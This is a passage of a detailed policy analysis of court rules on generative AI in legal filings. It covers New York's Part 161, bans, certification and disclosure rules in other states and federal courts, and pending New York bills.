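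Misread cases are harder to penalize than invented ones. An AI tool may present the losing side's argument as the court's ruling, and a lawyer may copy that summary without opening the decision. If the decision plainly holds the opposite, the judge can penalize the lawyer much as in *Ader*. But if the tool's reading is just plausible, the judge, who sees only the brief, can't tell whether the lawyer skipped the decision or read every page and argued aggressively. Part 130 also protects reasonable arguments for extending the law. *Ader* offers limited guidance because the three unsupported citations came alongside eleven invented citations and quotations.

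The reasonable-inquiry qualification may also protect someone who checked but missed something, such as a single altered word in a long quotation. What counts as reasonable is less clear for a self-represented litigant with no legal database. The self-represented father in the May 2026 case had to pay $250 although he had cited only one nonexistent case, according to Marshall Dennehey's *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down*.

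The widest gap is in criminal cases, where Part 130 does not apply. A defense lawyer or prosecutor who carelessly cites an invented case may breach the duty of competence, but breaks Rule 3.3 only if they know the case is false. A defendant without a lawyer is subject to neither Part 130 nor the ethics code. The committee acknowledged that some existing rules may not apply to self-represented litigants, yet it justified its proposed policy by saying that the duties "already apply to all submissions".

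## Four kinds of court rule on AI, and the case against a ban

Federal courts have long had a signature rule much like Part 130. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have support. Many federal judges still wrote special rules for AI. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on AI in court papers in 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts*. (A standing order gives a judge's general instructions for their cases.) Hundreds of federal and state judges have since issued orders or guidance. Before New York's committee chose a policy, one of its subcommittees compared what other courts had done.

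### The survey of court rules

The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts published the comparison as a spreadsheet in Appendix 8 of its report. The subcommittee started from a list kept by RAILS (Responsible AI in Legal Services), last updated in June 2025. It then used Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, to extract and analyze the passages on AI in each rule. The subcommittee checked the results for general accuracy but warned that they might contain mistakes.

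It sorted the rules into four categories and marked each entry "yes" or "no" for each category. The appendix gives no totals, but a count of its 90 entries produces these figures:

| Category | What the rule does | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Forbids AI in preparing filings, sometimes with exceptions | 6 |
| Certification | Makes filers who use AI state expressly that they have checked its output | 43 |
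| Disclosure | Makes filers say that they used AI, without a special certification | 16 |
| Informational | Warns of the risks or restates the duty to check | 19 |
| None of these | Has a "no" in all four columns | 7 |

The figures add up to 91 because one entry is both a prohibition and a certification rule.

A judge in the Northern District of Illinois prohibits parties from using AI to draft their memoranda "or as authority to support their motions." The federal district court in Nebraska requires every brief to include a certificate stating either that no generative AI program was used in drafting it or that a human signer verified all the generated text.

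The Northern District of Texas has a disclosure rule. Anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose that on the first page, under a special heading, and the judge may order the filer to identify the AI-written parts. Leaving out the heading counts as certifying that AI wrote none of the brief. The Texas Business Court, a state court, has an informational rule, which states that AI is not prohibited and that filers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

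All but one of the 43 certification entries are also marked as requiring disclosure. The most common approach on the list therefore requires filers to disclose their AI use and vouch for the result. The committee placed its own model rule mainly in the informational category, which has about a fifth of the entries.

The totals are a poor guide to what most courts want. Five entries are orders in individual cases in the Eastern District of Virginia, each containing nearly the same sentence about AI. Three more are matching orders by judges of the US Court of International Trade, who were worried about leaks of confidential business information, not false citations. The committee called the study nationwide, but it includes courts in Canada and New Zealand. One entry, from San Diego, concerns recording court proceedings, and another, from South Carolina, covers only judges and court staff.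 Above all, the list leaves out judges who considered Rule 11 or its state equivalent sufficient and wrote nothing about AI.

The committee's statement that bans are rare is better supported. The six prohibition entries come from five federal courts, and no state court on the list forbids AI in filings. Some are also narrow. Montana's applies to visiting lawyers in a single case. The Western District of North Carolina's covers only research and exempts the AI built into Westlaw, Lexis, Fastcase and Bloomberg.

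### The committee's two arguments

The committee argued first that a ban would be hard to apply and obey. Software companies keep adding AI to everyday applications, so a person preparing a court paper may be using it "while being excusably unaware that they are doing so."

Its second argument was that a ban would prevent valuable uses of AI. The supporting memorandum describes many uses of AI in law as "highly beneficial" but doesn't list any. Other parts of the report mention a Legal Aid Society tool that searches for relevant case law for its attorneys, and a program called Roxanne that helps New York City tenants with housing repair problems. The subcommittee on access to the courts added that meaningful restrictions on self-represented litigants might be impossible and, if possible, might discourage people from using a powerful tool that could help them.

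The memorandum states the second argument in a partly circular way. It says that if people use AI responsibly and deal with all its risks, a complete ban "would serve no valid purpose". That is true, but judges who ban AI do so because they doubt that people will use it responsibly.

### Two bans in Ohio

Christopher Boyko, a federal judge in the Northern District of Ohio, issued one of the broadest bans on the list. It bars lawyers and self-represented parties from using AI "in the preparation of any filing submitted to the Court." He may strike an offending pleading, impose a financial penalty, hold the filer in contempt or dismiss the lawsuit. Parties and lawyers who discover that any document in their case involved AI must tell the court immediately.

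The title of Boyko's order refers to generative AI, but the ban covers "Artificial Intelligence", which the order does not define. Read literally, the ban could cover a grammar checker or a phone's predictive text. Boyko exempted information from legal search engines, such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, and from internet search engines, such as Google and Bing, but did not mention word processors.

The federal court in Dayton, in the Southern District of Ohio, has a nearly identical ban. The appendix reproduces more than one version of it, and some also exempt Microsoft Suite products "such as Word". Unlike Boyko's order, the Dayton ban includes an explanation. It is meant to stop people from "citing false, misleading and/or hallucinated cases and law," not to keep them from using legal search engines or Microsoft products.

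The exemption for Word deals with the most obvious kind of accidental violation, but Word also works with Copilot, Microsoft's generative AI assistant. A lawyer who has Copilot draft an entire brief could argue that the exemption covers it. If the exemption does cover Copilot, the ban is easy to avoid. Otherwise, lawyers have to work out which features of Word they may use.

The exemptions for search engines raise a similar difficulty. Google now answers many searches with an AI-written summary, and Westlaw and Lexis both offer AI assistants, which can also hallucinate. A lawyer in Dayton may apparently rely on such an assistant for the law but may not ask ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph about the facts, even though that task is much less likely to produce a false citation.

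These exemptions also favor people with money, because legal databases charge for access while basic chatbots are free. The committee's subcommittee on bias worried that wealthier litigants and large firms can afford proprietary AI tools and others can't. The Ohio bans would widen this kind of gap, because a law firm could keep its Westlaw subscription while a self-represented plaintiff had to give up the only AI tool they could afford.

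The Ohio orders support the committee's first argument, but mainly because they are so broad. The one-sentence Illinois ban applies to drafting memoranda and to citing AI as authority, and nobody has a chatbot write a legal argument unintentionally. A judge could also limit a ban to generative AI, as the committee did with its own proposal, and excuse honest mistakes. Boyko's order already allows such mistakes to be excused, since it provides only that violators "may face sanctions". To oppose a narrow ban on having a chatbot write the brief, the committee has to rely mostly on its second argument.

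### The case for a ban

Starr's Texas order gives the appendix's fullest explanation of why AI should not write briefs. He acknowledged that generative AI has many uses in law, such as form divorces, discovery requests and predicting questions at oral argument, but wrote that "legal briefing is not one of them." The programs make up quotations and citations, he wrote, and may be biased. Lawyers swear an oath to set aside their prejudices, uphold the law and represent their clients, but the people who design the programs do not have to.

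Even so, Starr did not ban AI. Lawyers and self-represented litigants could instead certify that a human would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. A party who believed a program was accurate and reliable enough for briefing could also ask for permission and explain why.

A stronger argument for a ban than the one about oaths is that New York's approach works only if filers check their papers. The committee assumed that most would do so once they knew the risk. The lawyer in *Ader* knew it after his opponent exposed the mistakes in his first brief, yet his next brief was worse. Even conscientious filers will sometimes miss an invented case. The filer saves time by using AI, while the opponent and the judge do much of the work of finding the mistakes. A ban would keep AI-invented cases out of court papers if filers obeyed it.

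A judge usually can't tell whether someone has obeyed a ban, because an AI-assisted brief that a lawyer has checked thoroughly looks like any other brief. Judges normally become suspicious when a false citation turns up, and they can already penalize the filer for that under the existing rules. A ban may even complicate matters, because the judge would have to establish that the filer used AI, which Graham did not need to do in *Matter of Samuel*.

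A ban would probably most affect lawyers who read and follow standing orders, and those lawyers are also more likely to check their citations. It might still prevent some errors, since a lawyer who is careless about checking may still obey a direct order. The committee offered no evidence on whether courts with bans receive fewer false citations. People without lawyers, who account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database, may never see a particular judge's order. Those who see it and comply lose help they may not be able to get elsewhere.

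Paralegals and law students also work on briefs without having sworn an oath, and the lawyer who signs is responsible for what they write. Starr's concern about accuracy was well founded in 2023, but he wrote about the programs "in their current states". Models with search tools now invent authorities much less often, although they still misstate the law. A permanent ban would not adjust as the tools improve, whereas a duty to check citations becomes easier to meet.

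The committee was right to reject a ban for a whole state court system. A ban would be hard to enforce and its benefit is uncertain, while it would burden careful lawyers and people who can't afford a lawyer. But rejecting a ban doesn't settle whether the courts should require something more than the signature, and other states have since given different answers.

### Florida's rule for every signature

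Several of Florida's circuit courts, the state's main trial courts, had begun requiring filers to disclose AI use and certify their citations. The state's Supreme Court considered these orders reasonable but found that together they had created "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations" (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). New York's committee had wanted to avoid such a patchwork.

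On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida added a duty to the state's general signature rule in *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Anyone who signs a document filed in a Florida court now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." The duty took effect on June 15 and applies to both lawyers and self-represented litigants. Courts may impose appropriate sanctions if a filing is inconsistent with that representation. According to the ABA Journal, these could include a reprimand, dismissal of the case and an order to pay attorney fees.

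The court acted on its own initiative and without publishing a draft. The Appellate Practice Section of The Florida Bar noted that the court invited comments for 75 days afterward. New York had invited comments before adopting its rule.

On the same day, the Florida court also issued an administrative order that overrides the circuit courts' orders requiring AI disclosures or certifications, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). The order still allows judges to educate court users about AI and warn them about sanctions for inaccurate filings (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026).

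Florida and New York share the idea that whoever signs a filing should answer for its citations, and the legal column *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026) groups them together. But Florida's duty applies automatically to every signer, whether or not they used AI, while New York put its wording about fictitious cases into the optional model rule.

Florida's wording is narrower in one respect, because it covers only legal authorities, whereas New York's model rule also covers other fabricated material, such as invented facts. It is also unclear whether a real case, correctly identified, counts as "accurately cited" if it does not support the point the filer cites it for. If the phrase covers only names, numbers and quotations, the errors that are hardest to detect fall outside the new duty, and judges must deal with them under their older powers, which the court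 expressly left unchanged.

### Connecticut's duty to verify

Connecticut's judges chose a rule specifically about generative AI. On June 23, 2026, they published Section 4-9 of the Connecticut Practice Book, the state's collection of court rules, and it took effect immediately. Lawyers and self-represented filers must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, according to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. By filing a paper, they also represent that they have made "good faith, diligent efforts" to comply with their professional obligations and state law. Penalties can include ending the case.

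The phrase about diligent efforts is closer to Part 130's reasonable inquiry than to Florida's unqualified statement that the authorities exist. Connecticut's rule also covers AI-produced evidence, which New York's Part 161 leaves out.

Connecticut's Supreme Court and Appellate Court published their own generative AI rules, separate from Section 4-9, in July 2026. These rules also took effect immediately and set out further grounds for sanctions, Law360 reported in *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*.

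### Illinois and its local orders

The Illinois Supreme Court had a statewide policy much like New York's before New York did. The policy, which appears in the committee's appendix, says courts should not discourage AI use that complies with legal and ethical standards, and that disclosure "should not be required in a pleading." Under the policy, everyone who files a paper is accountable for the final product and must review AI-generated content thoroughly.

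The appendix also shows how much local orders can vary in a state with such a policy. It lists three orders from the Cook County court's mortgage foreclosure section. Two require filers to disclose any AI use, even for editing. The third, which borrows phrases from the Supreme Court's policy, says filers need not disclose it. The entries are undated, so the two stricter orders may be older than the policy.

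Another Illinois court, the 19th Judicial Circuit Court in Lake County, north of Chicago, adopted an order in 2025 that permits AI but is worded as prohibitions. Its *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* applies to lawyers and self-represented litigants. They may not submit AI-generated citations, case summaries or holdings that are fabricated or that they have not verified. They also may not use AI applications that compromise sensitive information, or use AI to create or alter evidence without disclosure and the judge's approval.

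The Lake County order defines AI very broadly, as "any technology that simulates human intelligence". In Boyko's order, that definition would prohibit a great deal of ordinary software. It matters much less in Lake County, where a person who uses a grammar checker violates the order only if they also submit an unverified citation or break one of the other specific prohibitions.

The Lake County order states no penalty. To penalize a filer, a judge there would have to use existing powers, such as Illinois Supreme Court Rule 137, which one of the Cook County orders cites as the basis for sanctioning unfounded filings. In practice, the order works much like New York's model rule because it restates filers' existing duties and identifies the particular danger.

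### The Fifth Circuit and the stalled federal effort

The best-known attempt at a certification rule in a federal appeals court failed. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring lawyers and self-represented filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a document or that a human had reviewed and approved all the generated text. Under the proposal, the court could have struck a document with a false certificate and sanctioned the filer. The court posted the responses in *Public Comments Regarding Proposed Local AI Rule*.

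In June 2024 the court decided not to adopt the rule. The judges reminded filers that they remained responsible for the accuracy of their papers and that using AI would not excuse a violation. New York's committee took essentially the same position the following year. In February 2026 the same court was still complaining about inaccurate filings prepared with AI.

No nationwide federal rule specifically on AI in court papers has followed. Misuse of AI was a leading topic when federal judiciary leaders met in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. By early November, efforts to write federal AI rules had stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Officials were moving toward shelving the project, Law360 reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

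That stalemate probably concerns evidence rather than briefs. The most prominent federal proposal on AI has been Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, published for comment in August 2025, which would set reliability standards for some machine-generated evidence. If that is the stalled project, we can infer little from it about whether judges would accept a national rule on citations. Both kinds of rule face the problem of defining AI, but a rule like Florida's avoids it by covering every citation, however the filer found it.

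Without a national rule, the requirements for federal filings depend on the district and often on the judge. The committee's appendix shows how they vary within Texas. A lawyer who uses AI to write a brief for the Northern District must disclose it on the first page. In the Southern District, a general order from May 2025 only cautions filers to check their papers and reminds them of Rule 11. But one judge in that district's Brownsville division requires lawyers to file a certificate about AI with the proposed case schedule, and will strike the filings of anyone who doesn't.

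## Whether lawyers should have to disclose that they used AI

The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts surveyed 90 rules, 58 of which require people who use AI in a filing to disclose it. The committee nevertheless recommended that New York's courts not require disclosure. In the memorandum supporting its proposal, it concluded that "no useful purpose is served by requiring such disclosure."

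### The committee's dilemma

The committee argues that disclosure adds nothing because the judge doesn't need to know that a lawyer used AI, whether or not the lawyer checked the draft. If a lawyer has a chatbot draft a brief, then reads every cited case and corrects the mistakes, the brief is accurate and it no longer matters what wrote the first draft. If the lawyer files the draft unread and it cites an invented case, the judge can penalize the lawyer whether the case came from a chatbot or a careless intern.

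The committee considered that a judge might want disclosure in order to read AI-assisted papers more skeptically. It said such skepticism "is simply not warranted" if the filer has checked the paper carefully.

But a judge who has just received a brief doesn't know whether the filer checked it. Until the judge knows, the use of AI is a clue that the brief may cite invented cases, because people seldom cite them without AI's help. In its reply about skepticism, the committee assumes that the judge already knows whether the filer checked the brief.

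The other half of the dilemma depends on someone noticing the invented case and the court being able to penalize the filer, and neither is certain. Part 130 does not apply in criminal cases, and a lawyer breaks Rule 3.3 only by knowingly making a false statement.

The dilemma does show that disclosing AI use does not by itself change the filer's duty to check the filing or, in civil cases, the judge's power to penalize a filer who didn't. Supporters of disclosure can accept this and still argue that disclosure would make false citations rarer or easier to find.

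### What disclosure could add

Having to write "I used AI to prepare this brief" may prompt a lawyer to check whether the citations are real. The committee doesn't consider this effect in its argument, which assumes the lawyer has already checked or failed to check. Yet it did value reminders, writing that its model rule has the "vital, additional purpose" of making people aware that AI programs invent things.

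However, a lawyer can truthfully disclose the use of AI without checking any of the cited cases. A special certification that a human has verified every citation is a more direct reminder to check them. It also has a legal effect that is missing from the dilemma. A lawyer who signs it without checking anything knows that it is false, so what would otherwise be carelessness becomes a knowing false statement under Rule 3.3.

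The committee thought the certification implicit in every signature was enough. An express certification may not make filers more careful, since they can certify by habit just as they sign by habit. The lawyer in *Matter of Samuel* expressly certified his reply and still filed false citations. A court that wants filers to vouch for their citations can ask everyone to do so, as Florida does, without making anyone disclose AI use.

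Disclosure could also help judges and opponents decide which papers to check first. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 briefs, half are written with AI, and 50 of those and 5 of the others contain a false citation. If every filer is honest, a judge who checks only the disclosed half will find 50 of the 55 bad briefs. The dilemma does not account for this benefit.

The benefit depends on careless filers disclosing too. Suppose 400 of the AI users disclose, and only 10 of their briefs contain false citations because these filers are careful. The other 100 don't disclose, and 40 of their briefs contain false citations. A brief without a disclosure is then three times as likely to contain a false citation as a brief with one (7.5% against 2.5%), so a judge who checked only the disclosed briefs would be checking the more reliable group. The benefit also shrinks as AI use spreads. If 950 of the 1,000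 filers use AI and all of them disclose it, checking only their briefs saves just 5% of the work.

Finally, disclosures could help courts measure the problem, a use the committee did not discuss. They could show how many papers people prepare with AI, which the existing counts of false citations cannot do. But if careless filers don't disclose, the figures will make AI-assisted papers look safer than they are. An anonymous survey of lawyers and an audit of randomly chosen briefs would give better numbers without labeling anyone's brief.

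### The case against disclosure rules

Two years before the committee's memorandum, one of its members helped write a broader critique of disclosure rules. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) examined the first wave of judges' orders, which followed news of the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. It appeared in *Judicature*, a journal about the courts. Paul Grimm is a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown work in computer science at the University of Waterloo.

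They objected first that many orders were vague. Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, told filers to disclose whether they had used AI "in any way", without limiting this to generative AI. Grossman and her co-authors asked whether a lawyer who edits a brief with Grammarly, a writing assistant, would have to report it. They also asked about legal databases that use AI to interpret searches, which they thought posed no risk of fake citations.

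Even if the definition is limited to generative AI, it can be unclear whether a lawyer has used it. When the Fifth Circuit was considering its certification rule, the lawyer Carolyn Elefant asked in a comment, quoted by Paykin, what counts as using AI. A lawyer may read a sentence that the software suggests and reject it, or accept it and later rewrite all but a few words.

This vagueness doesn't justify having no disclosure rule, because courts can reduce it with better drafting. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration only when AI has created or generated content in a document, and exempts tools that only suggest changes to what a person has written. Some borderline cases will remain, such as when a lawyer turns an AI-generated outline into prose.

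Grossman and her co-authors also worried about work product, the material a lawyer prepares for a case, which the law largely protects from the other side. How much a disclosure reveals depends on the order. Under Baylson's order, the opponent learns only that the lawyer used AI and verified the citations. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, also wanted to know which tool the lawyer used and how. Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade required filers to identify the specific passages that AI had drafted, and allowed other parties to file motions in response. An opponent could learn which arguments the lawyer had used AI to draft, and might start a separate dispute over that use.

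Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, requires every filing to include a certification of "the use, or non-use, of generative AI", signed by everyone who helped draft it. In April 2026 she rejected a plaintiff's objections to the order, including that it encroached on work product and violated his right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) supports her ruling on free speech, noting that courts already make filers state their word counts and say who paid for certain briefs. Courts may therefore be free to require disclosure even if it isn't useful.

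Disclosure rules can also stigmatize AI. While the Fifth Circuit was taking comments, EDRM's *Are We Choking the Golden Goose?*, by the retired judge Ralph Artigliere, raised the concern that overbroad rules were putting "undue stigma" on valuable tools. Some New York judges have been wary of AI itself. In *Matter of Samuel*, Graham called the court "dubious about using AI to prepare legal documents". In July 2025 Justice Nancy Bannon described using AI in connection with filings as a "sanctionable infraction", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks court orders on AI. A careful lawyer before such a judge would have good reason to avoid AI or to keep quiet about using it.

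Grossman and her co-authors also considered the orders redundant. They reasoned that if the penalties under Rule 11 don't deter people from filing invented cases, an individual judge's order is unlikely to do better. This holds for someone who knowingly takes the risk, but a person who has never heard of hallucinations may need information more than a threat. The article overstates what the ethics rules already cover because, like the committee's later report, it omits Rule 3.3's requirement that the lawyer act knowingly.

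They did not object to judges warning filers about AI, and they preferred court-wide rules, adopted after public comment, to individual orders. They also saw "no problem" with requiring self-represented litigants to disclose AI help. Some ethics committees already required disclosure when a lawyer secretly helps such a litigant write a paper, and they considered AI help similar.

The committee did not adopt that exception, although its dilemma is weakest for people without lawyers. They account for most of the known cases, they are not subject to the ethics code, and the committee reported that courts usually only warn them. Half the dilemma depends on the likelihood of a penalty, which is lower for them. But they are also less likely than lawyers to know about a disclosure rule, and they have more to lose from a judge's suspicion of AI. A plain-language notice would probably do more good,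 and the committee's subcommittee on access to the courts was considering adding one to the information people receive when a case begins.

### Judge Broderick's rule

A lawyer in Manhattan may have one case in state court, where the official policy is against disclosure, and another in the nearby federal court, where the judge requires it. Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in the Southern District of New York, added his rule on AI on October 29, 2025, five days after the committee's co-chairs sent their proposal to the Administrative Board. The rule, which appears in the court's *Individual Rules & Practices in Civil Cases* (2025), applies to lawyers and self-represented parties.

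The rule requires anyone who uses a generative AI tool "in the preparation of" a document filed with the court to disclose that use. Anyone who uses one to draft the document must also certify in it that they have independently verified whatever the AI drafted, including citations and quotations, and that the document complies with Rule 11. If a filer does neither, Broderick may impose sanctions, strike the document or choose another remedy.

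Broderick doesn't require filers to disclose that they gathered information with AI built into legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, although Westlaw's AI assistant can get the law wrong. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to find cases and then writes the brief alone has used AI in preparation and must disclose it. But because the AI drafted none of the text, the lawyer apparently doesn't have to certify anything, even though the cases may be invented.

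Broderick's court, the Southern District of New York, offers a model form called the *Certificate Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The signer states that they, "or someone under my supervision", used an AI tool in preparing the filing. A partner who signs it therefore has to find out whether junior lawyers and assistants used AI. This is a practical advantage over an ordinary signature, which a partner can give without asking about AI.

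Disclosing AI use doesn't necessarily lead a filer to check the output. In *Perez v. Evans*, which Broderick decided a month before the date of his rule, a self-represented plaintiff told the court 17 times that he was using ChatGPT, Ropes & Gray report. His filing still contained invented citations and quotations, though his disclosures made the source of the errors obvious. Broderick called hallucinations "a tremendous waste" of time but imposed no sanctions, partly because the plaintiff had been open about using AI.

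Early compliance with the new rule was uncertain. In November 2025 Broderick suspected another self-represented plaintiff of using AI because of persistent misquotations, including two invented quotations in a recent letter, and reminded him of the rule. The following week, in *Bonsignore*, he told the parties to declare which of their documents, if any, they had prepared with generative AI. He said he would strike any such document that lacked the signed certificate. A few weeks is too short to judge the rule, especially since some litigants may not have read it.

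Other federal judges in New York have set different requirements. Arlene Lindsay, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District, requires disclosure of any "AI" but a certification only for text drafted by generative AI. Read literally, her disclosure requirement could cover a grammar checker. John Cronan, who sits in the same court as Broderick, told the plaintiffs in one case that if they used generative AI again, they would have to certify that they had personally reviewed their citations and describe how they did so. A filer who has checked nothing will find that description harder to write than a standard sentence, and the judge can test it.

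### Whether disclosure rules work

No published study appears to have compared how often false citations turn up in courts with and without disclosure rules, or measured how many filers obey the rules. Such a comparison would be difficult because, as Browning (2025) describes it, judges adopted their standing orders in response to filings full of hallucinations. Courts with rules may therefore have had more false citations to begin with, and their judges may look harder for them, which would make the rules seem useless or even harmful.

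A court also has no reliable way to catch people who use AI and don't disclose it. Grossman and her co-authors pointed to an experiment in which detection software wrongly identified essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. If a judge used such software to enforce a disclosure rule, honest filers with plain prose or limited English could face false accusations.

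Paykin sees a trend away from disclosure. He cites a Law360 report that about 16% of federal district and magistrate judges had issued some kind of AI order by February 2024, and writes that most have since withdrawn or narrowed their orders or let them lapse. In November 2025, Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, instead described "an evolving trend toward mandatory transparency," using New York courts as its example. Florida's 2026 decision to override its circuit courts' disclosure orders supports Paykin's view, but Broderick's rule and the Colorado order do not. Even a clear trend would mainly reflect judges' preferences and would not show whether the rules prevent errors.

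### Assembly Bill 8546

New York's legislature could still overrule the court system's policy. Assembly Member Charles Lavine introduced Assembly Bill 8546 on May 20, 2025, before the committee had finished its proposal. The bill, *An Act to amend the civil practice law and rules* (2025), would change the statute that governs procedure in civil cases. Anyone serving a paper "drafted with the assistance of generative artificial intelligence" would have to attach a separate affidavit, or sworn statement, disclosing the use of AI and certifying that a human being had reviewed the source material and verified the AI-generated content. The requirement would also cover appellate briefs and would take effect 90 days after the bill became law.

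The bill defines generative AI very broadly, to include the use of "machine learning technology, software, automation, and algorithms to perform tasks", and even an "embodied robot" that achieves goals by perceiving and planning. Paykin points out that this describes AI in general, not just generative AI. He says it would cover Word's grammar suggestions, Google Translate, predictive text and the calendar on a lawyer's phone. The calendar is a weak example, since the bill requires an affidavit only if the technology helped to draft the paper. But grammar suggestions and predictive text do help with drafting, so lawyers might attach the affidavit to almost everything, and judges would soon stop reading it.

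Paykin also objects that the bill has no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. A person who knowingly swears a false affidavit could be prosecuted for perjury, but a person who doesn't file one could not. The bill would therefore put filers who submit the affidavit at more legal risk than those who ignore the requirement. The bill also has no grace period for correcting a mistake and no protection for confidential work. The lack of confidentiality protection may matter little, because filers would not have to name the AI tool or identify the passages it generated.

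The strongest part of the bill is the sworn certification. Part 130 requires a reasonable inquiry, whereas the affidavit would require a person to swear that someone had verified the AI's output. A lawyer who hadn't checked would have to lie under oath or break the rule by omitting the certification. The legislature could keep the benefit of certification and drop the troublesome definition by requiring every filer to certify that they have checked their authorities.

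Lavine's bill covers only civil cases. In September 2025, Assembly Member Keith Brown introduced a similar disclosure bill, also titled *An Act to amend the civil practice law and rules* (2025), that would also cover criminal cases. A disclosure duty is easier to justify in criminal cases because Part 130 does not apply to them, so the committee could not say that the existing signature rule already covers the problem.

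An earlier version of the proposal, the New York State Senate's *S9640*, never left committee in the 2023–24 session. State Senator Luis Sepúlveda introduced a matching bill on April 6, 2026, less than two weeks after Zayas signed the order adopting Part 161. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 19 to 0 and sent it to the full Senate on April 21, according to *Relates to requiring disclosure of use of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

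According to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9794* (2026), Sepúlveda's bill was still awaiting a Senate vote in mid-June. Lavine's was still in the Assembly's Judiciary Committee. There is no sign that either house has passed the measure since. If it doesn't pass by the end of 2026, when the two-year session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If it becomes law, its affidavit requirement will take precedence over Part 161's policy in civil cases, because court administrators can't override a statute.

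California's legislators, like New York's, are considering a disclosure requirement. On June 30, 2026, an Assembly committee unanimously approved a bill that would make lawyers verify their citations and disclose some uses of AI in court work, according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026).

### When a court may still ask about AI

The committee's policy against requiring disclosure applies only "upon submitting papers". A judge who later finds a suspicious citation may ask whether the filer used AI. In *Ader v. Ader*, the lawyer conceded that he had used it only after being questioned at a hearing. The answer can help the judge decide whether to distrust the rest of the paper and whether the filer is being honest.

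This limit is sensible, but it doesn't fit the dilemma very well. If the use of AI were irrelevant to every unchecked paper, it would still be irrelevant after the judge found a mistake. A better explanation is that asking everyone at filing burdens many careful people and gets unreliable answers from careless ones, while asking about a suspect citation affects few people and is more likely to produce useful information. That is a stronger argument against routine disclosure than the dilemma, but it depends on facts about compliance and stigma that nobody has measured.

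The other limit concerns evidence, which the committee left out of its definition of a court paper. A judge can assess a legal argument by reading it and looking up the cases, however the lawyer wrote it, but the value of a recording depends on where it came from. If AI generated a voice on the recording, checking citations won't reveal it, and a jury may believe the voice is real.

The committee's evidence subcommittee wanted early disclosure of any evidence that AI had generated or enhanced, such as a sharpened video image. Lawyers would also have to disclose whether their expert witnesses had used AI in forming an opinion. The subcommittee explained that AI systems often don't show how they reached a result and may leave no record of what they changed. The other side may need its own expert to examine the material.

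New York courts also apply the *Frye* test, under which expert testimony based on a new scientific technique is admissible only if scientists generally accept the technique. Deciding that can take a separate hearing. The subcommittee wanted parties to raise such issues at least 30 to 60 days before trial, so that they wouldn't interrupt the trial. It thought the state's rules on exchanging information before trial already required lawyers to disclose AI-generated evidence, and warned that failing to do so could lead to the evidence being excluded, sanctions or a mistrial.

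A state judge, Justice Alexander Tisch, has already ordered a plaintiff to produce a whole ChatGPT conversation so that the defense could prepare for the rest of the pretrial questioning. In the August 2025 case, which Ropes & Gray summarizes, the plaintiff questioned the defendant's representative and introduced ChatGPT's summary of an article about an alleged arrest. The defendant said ChatGPT had invented the article, and the plaintiff couldn't find it.

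The division between papers and evidence is least clear for affidavits. The committee's proposal lists an affidavit as a court paper but excludes anything a party offers as evidence, and a witness's affidavit is often both. If a lawyer has a chatbot draft one, the judge may well want to know whether the account is the witness's own. The reasons for disclosing AI-made evidence also apply to such an affidavit, even though it looks like any other paper a lawyer prepares.

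## What Part 161 says and how far it binds judges

Part 161 is about two pages long, and its policy against routine disclosure is one sentence. Chief Administrative Judge Zayas's order, which the New York State Unified Court System published in March 2026, divides the rule into four sections and an appendix. The sections describe how courts should treat AI in court papers. They don't tell lawyers or litigants to do anything, so a filer can't violate them. All the instructions to filers are in the appendix's model rule, which applies only before a judge who has adopted it.

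Some accounts of Part 161 wrongly imply that it requires lawyers in every courtroom to review AI-assisted papers carefully. NYSBA's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System Has* (2026), a notice credited to the court system, described the rule this way, as did Paykin. The mistake makes little difference in most civil cases, because Part 130 already requires a reasonable inquiry. It matters more in criminal cases, which Part 130 does not cover.

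### The text, section by section

Section 161.1 applies the policy to every court in the state system, "in both civil and criminal cases." That includes the town and village courts, which Part 130 leaves out.

Section 161.2 defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. The system must also take in information about its surroundings, automatically turn that information into a model, and use the model to "formulate options for information or action." The section defines a paper as any document, other than evidence, that a lawyer or party prepares for submission to a court, such as a brief or an affidavit.

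The policy in Section 161.3 is that courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI tools to prepare papers, as long as they meet the duties that apply to anyone who submits a paper. Courts also should not require them to disclose that use when they submit the paper.

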